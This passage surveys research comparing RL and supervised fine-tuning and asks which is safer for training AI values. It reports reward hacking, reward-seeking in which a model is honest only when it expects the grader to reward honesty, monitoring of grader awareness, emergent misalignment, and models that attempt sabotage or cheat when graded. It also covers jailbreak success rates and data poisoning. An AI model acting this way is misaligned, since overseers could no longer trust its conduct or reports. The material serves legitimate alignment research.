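In the earlier batch of four rollouts for 17 × 24, one wrote 340 and three wrote 360, and only one of those three corrected itself. Rejection sampling keeps the two rollouts that reached 408, so its training text contains 340 and 360 once each. SFT on this text moves the probability of 360 towards one half. If the model writes 360 three-quarters of the time, as in this batch, SFT lowers that probability, as GRPO does. If the model writes 360 only 40% of the time and the batch overrepresents it by chance, SFT raises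 the probability, while GRPO still lowers it. Both methods make the correction "no, 17 × 2 = 34" more likely, so rejection sampling can teach recovery too.

### What is lost with the failures?

RAFT learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but its responses quickly became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. A model that concentrates on a few kinds of response is less likely to produce a better one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) adds that an error the model keeps making is never explicitly penalised, and that repeated rounds can push the model towards whatever patterns the scorer rewards.

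Xiong and colleagues also tested a basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 for each right answer and −1 for every wrong one. It did worse than RAFT++ with both models, reaching 53.9% and 24.2%. Much of the harm came from problems on which all the responses were wrong. GRPO ignores those problems, and this accounted for most of its lead over the basic method.

This seems to contradict Chen, Zheng and colleagues, who found a benefit from training only on problems where every rollout had failed. But they measured success within 256 attempts, while Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy on a single attempt. Making all of a model's wrong answers less likely may spread its probability over many alternatives, which would improve success within 256 attempts but reduce accuracy on a single attempt.

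Some developers combine filtering with RL. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes training specialist recommendation models with GRPO, then using SFT on their filtered responses to combine their skills in one model. The results were mixed, and in some areas the model's first recommendation did not become more accurate.

### How often does the model need to write new text?

Filtering one set of responses and reusing it would save most of the rollouts. To see what this gives up, let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that wrote the text and $u=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The expected reward is the average of $uR$ over the old model's responses. Since $u\ge 1+\log u$,

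$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[R\,(1+\log u)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered text plus a constant, so SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents this proof, which follows work by Qin and Springenberg.

The bound is exact when $u=1$ and gets looser as the model changes, until sampling new text resets $u$ to 1. If a successful response becomes ten times less likely, its contribution falls from 1 to 0.1 in the true objective but to −1.3 in the bound. SFT on stored text therefore penalizes the model too much for making any stored success less likely, even when the model has found a better way to solve the problem.

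In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the resampling matters. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They removed the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the average from GRPO, and set the reward to 1 for a correct response of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 otherwise. This reduced GRPO to SFT on the model's own short, correct responses, newly sampled at each step, which they call on-policy SFT.

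Across five mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 70%, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. On-policy SFT needed about half as much time and memory per step as an RL method with a similar reward, and about 30% as much time overall.

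For comparison, the larger model generated and filtered enough responses for 50 steps at once, then trained on them for one pass, and did this seven times in all. Its responses became only slightly shorter, and its accuracy dropped substantially. Evidently, the training text had to be recent as well as the model's own, and refreshing it every 50 steps was too slow.

By contrast, Lightning OPD successfully reused stored rollouts for distillation on mathematics. A teacher's probabilities can make a stored token more or less likely, depending on the student's current behaviour, whereas SFT always makes it more likely and so keeps reinforcing habits the model would otherwise have lost.

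On-policy SFT is also sensitive to the sampling temperature and to how the loss is normalised. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, made responses too short and reduced accuracy. Temperatures above 1 made training unstable. When Zhao and colleagues divided each response's loss by that response's length, short responses had too much influence, and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Dividing by the length of the longest response in the batch prevented this.

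The task suited filtering unusually well because the models could already solve most of the problems and only had to favour their shorter solutions. The loss of variety that Xiong and colleagues observed would probably do more harm to a model that rarely succeeds, because such a model has more to explore.

### Training on text from earlier checkpoints

Trajectory-mixed supervision is meant to give much of the benefit of fresh text without a reward. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model with ordinary SFT on a teacher's correct solutions and saves ten checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint writes a response to every training prompt. A new copy of the starting model then trains on a mixture of targets, a quarter of them the original solutions and the rest from the checkpoints. Because the copy changes in roughly the same way as the first model did, the checkpoints'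 text should resemble what the copy itself would write.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions that the training did not include.

| Training | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 80.5% |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 80.3% | 42.7% |
| SFT on the starting model's own responses | 77.4% | 51.8% |
| Trajectory-mixed supervision | 81.1% | 79.2% |
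| GRPO | 81.5% | 80.2% |

Trajectory-mixed supervision came close to GRPO on both tests, so it avoided nearly all of the forgetting that SFT caused. It needs two training runs and ten responses per prompt, but the number of rollouts is fixed in advance. It also needs good solutions for the first run.

Without selection or outside influence, the expected gradient from a model's own text is zero, by the earlier argument about subtracting a constant. Thinking Machines tested this by training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses to chat prompts. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate.

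The likely explanation is that the gradient is zero only on average. Each batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first update moves the model in a random direction. After that, the stored text comes from a slightly different model than the one being trained, so training on it is off-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because it keeps training the student to match a fixed teacher.

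Trajectory-mixed supervision doesn't filter its text either, but the checkpoints had learned from the teacher's solutions, so their text contains something new. The result in the third row of the table is more puzzling. Training the starting model on its own responses raised its MATH score by 15 points, even though those responses should have contained little new for it to learn. The gain would make sense if Khan and colleagues had removed the wrong answers first.

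### Reweighting fixed text

Without generating any new rollouts, a developer can change how much each stored token counts. Importance-weighted SFT, for example, multiplies a token's loss by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a reference model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that this tightens the lower bound that ordinary SFT maximises. The software keeps the weights between 0.2 and 1.8 so that no example dominates.

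Other methods differ in which text they give more weight. Wu and colleagues' dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability under the model, which reduces the weight of unlikely text. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead weights each demonstration by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current chance of answering that question correctly, so questions the model already answers well count for less. This imitates the baseline in GRPO, which gives a success on an easy problem a small advantage.

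Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a token's own probability is the wrong thing to look at. What matters is whether the model would plausibly continue as the demonstration does after that token. Their method, PEAR, weights the loss at position $t$ by

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},$$

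where $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstrations, $T$ is the length of the response and $\gamma=0.999$ slightly discounts distant tokens. If the rest of a solution is much less likely under the student than under the model that wrote it, the tokens leading up to it count for little.

Zhang and colleagues cap the ratios, as developers do when they train on stale rollouts, so no single token can reduce the weight by more than about 8%. However, 30 consecutive tokens at that limit reduce the weight of everything before them to about 9% of what it would otherwise be. Calculating the weights takes little compute because it only requires the two models' probabilities for existing text.

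Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, then trained all of them with the same GRPO procedure. The figures are average accuracy on mathematics after both stages. One-step weighting uses only each token's own ratio.

| SFT stage before GRPO | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 9% | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| One-step weighting | 10% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
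| PEAR | 12% | 26% | 44% | 41% |

PEAR also beat dynamic fine-tuning on three sets of competition problems, but it prepares models for RL rather than replacing it. Before RL with GRPO, models trained with PEAR sometimes did no better than those trained with ordinary SFT. Conversely, of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried on logic puzzles, the one that gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model its best score after SFT gave it the worst score after RL.

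The largest improvement was with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. PEAR raised its average accuracy after GRPO from 14% to 39%, and its score on MATH-500 was 72%, compared with 36% after ordinary SFT. But the same model scored 86% on MATH-500 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments without any further training. Although the two studies may have allowed responses of different lengths, PEAR probably limited the damage from SFT on unsuitable text more than it improved the model.

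PEAR can also use wrong answers, by training the model to give them lower probability. When half of the 100,000 examples were wrong answers, the models did even better after RL. But the wrong answers came from another model, so the student learns what to avoid only where its own mistakes are similar.

Reweighting cannot add prefixes that the data lack, so it gives the model no more practice than ordinary SFT at continuing after errors that the demonstrations don't contain. The proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* assumes that any response the trained model can produce was also possible under the model that generated the data.

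### Labelling text as good or bad

Conditional training keeps the bad text and tells the model that it is bad. The software scores each passage, puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it and trains on everything with the ordinary loss. To get a response, the software starts it with the "good" marker. A model that fits the data perfectly would then write $y$ with probability

$$P(y\mid\text{good})=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(\text{good})}.$$

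A perfect fit to the good text alone would give this same distribution. But here the model also learns what bad text looks like and facts that appear only in the bad text.

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with 124 million parameters and used an automatic score to label each sentence. Conditional training reduced the average score for offensive content from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same labels.

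Conditional training provides examples of failure, but it doesn't necessarily teach recovery. Suppose a text ending in 428 is labelled "bad" and one ending in 408 is labelled "good". If the model starts with the "good" label and still writes 360, the data cover this case only if some good texts include a corrected mistake.

### Does safety from pretraining last?

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate version to a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful passages with explanations of the dangers. They also added refusals and moral lessons to the training data, and inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in harmful text.

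A procedure called SafeBeam uses the tag to steer the model. At each step, it takes several possible continuations and computes the probability that the tag would be the next token after each one. It discards the half where the tag is most probable and keeps the most likely of the remaining continuations.

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts the model complied with) after pretraining, after fine-tuning that included safety examples, and again after harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems. A commenter on Roger Dearnaley's essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM* listed the results.

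| Model | After pretraining | After safety tuning | After mathematics tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues describe the last increase as marginal for their models. The commenter objected that mathematics tuning had brought the attack success rate back to 88% of its original level for the standard model, and to 80% and 72% for the other two, so all three had lost most of the protection from safety tuning. Safety tuning had also reduced the standard model's rate by a factor of 28, far more than safety pretraining did.

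Dearnaley, who hopes this kind of pretraining can replace RL for alignment, conceded that the wording was debatable. But the rate rose by only 8.3 percentage points with SafeBeam, compared with 37.2 for the standard model, and safety pretraining did better at every stage.

Both are right, because they describe different kinds of protection. The effect of safety tuning largely vanished, while the effect of pretraining remained. With SafeBeam, attacks succeeded 26% as often as on the standard model after pretraining, and 21% as often at the end. But much of that advantage comes from how SafeBeam selects text, not from training alone. The study also didn't include RLHF, so it can't show whether protection from RL would have lasted longer than protection from SFT.

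Adding the tags only during fine-tuning was much less effective, with a final rate of about 30% instead of about 8%. Simply removing harmful text, so that the model saw only the safest text, raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten passages lowered it to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. A model may need to see harmful requests to learn how to refuse them.

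### Adding good examples instead of removing bad ones

Later work on a different kind of behaviour also favours adding text over removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI. They then gave the models questions in which an AI could choose an acceptable action or a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The added documents described situations similar to those in only some of the questions.

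| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, matching documents | Harmful choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference lasted through further training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model made harmful choices 34% of the time, while the model given good examples did so 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

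Filtering helped in Tice and colleagues' study but did harm in *Safety Pretraining*, perhaps because the tests differed. Refusing a harmful request requires recognising it, while in Tice and colleagues' test the model picks between two actions that are both described in the question. One of their results does suggest that bad examples can be useful. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on unfiltered data.

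Each of these questions tests a single choice, so they don't show how a model behaves after it has taken a wrong step. Tice and colleagues also didn't use RL, which might weaken or strengthen what the model learned in pretraining.

### Which parts of RL does each method keep?

The table compares the methods by three features of RL.

| Method | Model's own prefixes | Learning from failures | Repeated resampling |
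|---|---|---|---|
| RL, such as GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejection sampling, expert iteration | Yes | No | Once per round |
| SuperHF, on-policy SFT | Yes | No | At every step |
| Trajectory-mixed supervision | Approximately, from earlier checkpoints | No | No |
| SFT on the model's own unfiltered text | Only at the start | No | No |
| Reweighted SFT | No | Optional in PEAR | No |
| Conditional training | No | Yes, as text labelled "bad" | No |

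## Which method is safer for training values and behaviour?

Developers use both RL and supervised training to make models honest, cautious and unwilling to help with crimes, so the choice between them affects safety as well as cost. RL repeatedly samples new outputs from a model and reinforces the ones that score well. This helps the model learn skills, but it can also teach the model to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Supervised training doesn't search for high-scoring outputs, but a model can still learn unexpected lessons from the examples it copies.

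### The argument for avoiding RL

In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Roger Dearnaley argues that developers should not use RL to train a model's values, because RL sets a learner against a rater. If the rater overrates some kind of response, training will tend to make the learner produce it. Human raters are open to flattery. An automatic rater would have to be much more capable than the learner to have no exploitable flaws, and nobody can build such a rater for the most capable models. Dearnaley allows a possible exception for tasks such as mathematical proof, where a checking program may be flawless.

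Supervised training involves no such contest. If 99% of the training text shows good behaviour, Dearnaley expects the model to behave well about 99% of the time, at least on prompts like those in training. Developers can inspect the text before training, and when the model fails they can look for the documents responsible and edit them.

Dearnaley therefore proposes using the rater to label a fixed dataset for conditional training, the method Korbak and colleagues tested. Because the rater only marks each passage as good enough or not, training doesn't push the model toward ever higher scores.

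A model that behaves well 99% of the time can still do a lot of harm. Over 100 decisions, it has only a 37% chance of making no bad ones. Dearnaley suggests combining several models, for example by majority vote. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But voting doesn't help when the models fail on the same prompts, as copies of one model tend to do.

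### Can a dataset contain what nobody has done?

Steven Byrnes, who also writes about alignment, replied that powerful abilities may require RL. An AI that founds an innovative company needs ideas that aren't in any collection of past examples, so it has to try things and learn from the results. Dearnaley suggested recording a successful founder's thoughts and actions, labelling the unwise or unethical parts, and training on the transcript. Byrnes answered that people can't write down all their thoughts, and that Jeff Bezos founded Amazon without such a transcript to learn from.

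Byrnes also issued a challenge to build a superhuman player for a new version of chess, in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, without RL or years of hand-coding. Another commenter pointed out that changing the rules in an ordinary chess program would probably be enough. Byrnes conceded the example and suggested Go instead. He conceded more than he needed to, because a chess program without RL still works by exploring possible moves.

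DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence for Byrnes, since it improved greatly at mathematics through RL without any worked solutions. But this argument is about abilities. People can easily write examples of honest advice or a polite refusal, so a developer could use RL for skills and supervised training for values. However, RL for skills may change the values that supervised training instilled.

### Does a model behave like its training data?

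Dearnaley's 99% figure assumes that a model reproduces the distribution of its training text. One commenter objected that a small amount of deliberately poisoned data can influence a model disproportionately, and that a prompt setting the model up as an assistant or agent already moves it far from ordinary web text. Dearnaley accepted that the match is approximate and advised against unusual prompts. Developers can't always follow that advice, because users and websites supply much of what a deployed model reads.

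Labels have the same weakness. Another commenter asked how the harmfulness tag in *Safety Pretraining* would apply to a plan that nobody had thought of, which resembles neither the tagged nor the untagged text. Dearnaley replied that people face this problem too, and suggested training the model to treat very unfamiliar plans as harmful until proven otherwise.

A third objection is that supervised training, like RLHF, can teach flattery. If developers choose examples because people approve of them, the model may learn to agree with people and praise them. This is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how often this selection happens.

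Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a labeller accepts 90% of the flattering answers but only 60% of the frank ones. After one round of training on the accepted answers, the model flatters the user 27% of the time. If the developer repeats the process with new answers from the trained model, the odds of flattery rise by half in every round. The last column of the table shows a rare exploit that the labeller accepts twice as often as other answers.

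| Rounds of sampling, filtering and training | Flattery | Rare exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 94% | 9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99% |

These figures assume constant acceptance rates. In practice, other answers improve during training and are accepted more often, which slows the growth of the exploit.

### Why sampling finds the grader's mistakes

The table describes repeated SFT on filtered text, without an RL algorithm. The danger comes from the loop, in which the model writes more of whatever scored well and the grader scores it again. The same kind of selection made rare worked solutions common in the parity example. It makes a trick common just as effectively as a correct method, as long as both earn the reward. A fixed dataset may also contain text that the labeller overrates, but the amount doesn't grow during training.

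Dearnaley makes a similar distinction between online and offline RL. An online learner controls which responses the rater sees, so it can find the rater's mistakes anywhere, while an offline learner can exploit only the mistakes in a fixed set of ratings. Offline training gives incomplete protection, because DPO, an offline method, can shift probability to unrated responses outside its data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, fitted smaller reward models to its judgments, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's score approximately followed

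$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d),$$

with constants fitted to each case. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and any further selection makes the responses worse. Best-of-$N$ sampling doesn't train the language model at all, so the decline can't be a peculiarity of RL. Any strong selection by a flawed score can cause it.

This fits the view of porby, a pseudonymous alignment writer, who argued in a separate discussion that a method's name matters less than how much freedom it leaves the optimiser. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a mountain 15 kilometres away. If training succeeds at all, the robot may have learned to walk, or it may have learned to exploit a simulator bug that throws it across the map. Rewarding every correctly placed step leaves far fewer possibilities.

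By this standard, on-policy distillation leaves the model little freedom because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while rewarding an agent only for the final result of a long task leaves it a lot. Porby added that practical RL never gives a model complete freedom, since a model that almost never earns a reward learns nothing. Another participant objected that MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, had enough structure to learn and still found strategies nobody could have predicted. Porby agreed that this was possible. The amount of freedom is therefore a better guide to the risk than the label "RL", but developers may find it hard to judge before training.

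Imitating an RL-trained model doesn't remove the risk either, because SFT on its outputs can pass on any unintended strategy that RL found.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model can exploit a flaw in its reward even if it has no concept of a grader. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay defended RL by pointing out that the model doesn't see the reward, and that training only makes high-scoring responses more likely. The commenter added that a sufficiently capable model might learn to aim for reward if RL went on long enough. Researchers call this reward-seeking, which means the model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

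Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for reward and one that aims to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The two parties had to disagree because, in earlier experiments, models that learned one party's preference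 tended to attribute it to others as well.

Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models were checkpoints from an RL run that developed the abilities of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, between the two copies.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
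|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on the grader.

The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more closely on details such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, with no grader involved, the results changed little over the run. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage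 points.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so they can't show how the released o3 behaved. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more alignment training would necessarily solve the problem. A model that predicts its grader correctly already earns full reward, so training has nothing to correct. Reading the model's reasoning may miss such cases. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

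The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. It may have had less RL than o3 or be less able to reason about its grader, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Varied training might make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* argues this using a simple mathematical model. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced by 100 updates, but working out what the grader rewards can help on all 10,000. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the tasks are varied enough. This is a problem for developers, who usually add variety to prevent a model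 from learning narrow tricks.

### Side effects of a correct reward

Even a perfect reward can make behaviour that it doesn't measure more common. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it overstates its certainty in 40% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 30% overall. If training keeps only the correct answers, the figure rises to 40%, although the reward measures only correctness.

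Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let an update multiply the probability of each response $y$ by $w(y)$, where the average of $w$ is 1, and let $z(y)$ measure a trait. The average of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z]=\mathbb{E}[wz]-\mathbb{E}[z]=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z).$$

In the example, $w$ is 2 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the covariance is 0.1, the rise from 30% to 40%. In experiments with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed. Filtering before SFT has the same side effect, but RL applies the selection again after every update.

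Good behaviour before RL only partly protects against bad behaviour afterwards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's behaviour after SFT helps to predict its behaviour after RL, but some habits become much more or less common. The prediction improves when it includes how much more reward each habit earns than the alternatives. If a habit earns $g$ standard deviations more, its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to $g$.

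A habit that appears in 1% of responses has to gain 4.6 in log-odds to reach half of them, and one that appears in 0.01% has to gain 9.2. If the log-odds rise at a constant rate, making a bad habit 100 times rarer only doubles the time it takes to reach half of responses, unless it becomes so rare that no rollout contains it. The report's equation for the reward, fitted to a single run, predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

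These results suggest that developers can either change the reward so that a bad habit no longer has an advantage, or change what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues for the second approach, on the grounds that a reward can only evaluate behaviour that exploration produces. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help developers find the cause of a bad habit before choosing a remedy.

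### How supervised training can go wrong

The best-known failure of supervised training is emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the original experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines and proposed ways of making money that involved theft and violence. In follow-up work, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds also expressed 19th-century opinions about women.

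Dearnaley's rule about matching the training distribution can't predict this, because the fine-tuning data contained nothing about boredom or women. Someone reading every example would have found insecure code but no harmful medical advice. The model seems to have inferred what sort of writer would produce such code and then imitated that writer on other topics.

Bad behaviour learned through RL has sometimes spread less. The same essay reports that Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst RL tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On other tests of its values it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it agreed to such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A developer who tested this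 model only in ordinary conversations would have missed the problem.

RL can produce broad misalignment too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on real programming tasks at Anthropic. The model learned to cheat, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. Preventing the cheating, adding varied RLHF safety training, and inoculation prompting (telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable) all helped. The article's own experiments used RL alone and produced cheating without such severe effects. The documents may therefore have contributed to the earlier result, although the models and tasks also differed.

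Imitation can also transmit traits that are invisible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model, copied from the original and trained on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the student came from a different base model. Filtering a teacher's responses for bad content may therefore not be enough when teacher and student share a base model, as they often do in self-distillation.

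Supervised safety training can also be fragile. Refusals may hold only at the start of a response unless the training includes recovery examples. Later SFT for another purpose can also largely undo them, as training on harmless mathematics examples did in *Safety Pretraining*. RL may do less damage, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it causes less forgetting than SFT. If refusals behave like other abilities, RL would be the safer way to add a new skill, provided its reward doesn't favour bad behaviour. But that study measured abilities, so its evidence about values is indirect.

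### What laboratories report

Recent work at AI companies shows that both methods can improve behaviour well beyond the training examples. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This cut agentic misalignment to zero in tests where the model faced such a dilemma itself and could act through tools. The training chats contained no tools, so the model had learned something more general than a set of approved actions.

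Anthropic also trained Claude on documents about its constitution, the company's written statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. These were ordinary texts for next-token training rather than demonstrations of how to answer. They improved behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later RL. In one test, the copies that behaved better at the start of RL on harmlessness tasks still behaved better throughout it. RL that rewards only success at programming would be a harder test, because it does less to reinforce those values.

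Training on documents can also change what a model learns from demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of the intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had seen first. An example of good behaviour is usually consistent with several motives, and the documents apparently help determine which one the model learns. Such documents give developers a partial remedy for the unpredictable generalisation seen in emergent misalignment.

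In the results on reward-seeking, the late o3 checkpoint also behaved better after training on documents that described honesty as desirable, but only when the documents said that the grader rewarded it. A model like this might treat a description of good values as information about what its graders want, so tests of such training should include situations where the model has no reason to expect a grader.

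OpenAI has tried using RL to train values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The reward was based on written criteria for what a good response to each conversation should do, rather than on a simple check of an answer or a model of human preferences between two responses.

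The new model did better than a model that had the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the new model did significantly worse on three. In another run, the added conversations covered only health, but the model also improved on tests of cheating at programming and deceptive reasoning. Good behaviour can evidently generalise from a narrow area, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment.

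Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the one trained on beneficial traits kept more of its good behaviour. They say more work is needed to explain why. Their baseline used standard RL, so the experiment shows the value of the added conversations and their rewards, not an advantage of RL over SFT. SFT on the best responses to the same conversations might have helped as much.

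The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* notes that nobody has yet compared the OpenAI and Anthropic approaches directly. The two companies used different models, data and tests, so their results can't be ranked. A fair comparison would give SFT and RL the same starting model, conversations and grader, then measure how each trained model behaves under harmful fine-tuning, on unfamiliar tasks and when nothing suggests it is being graded.
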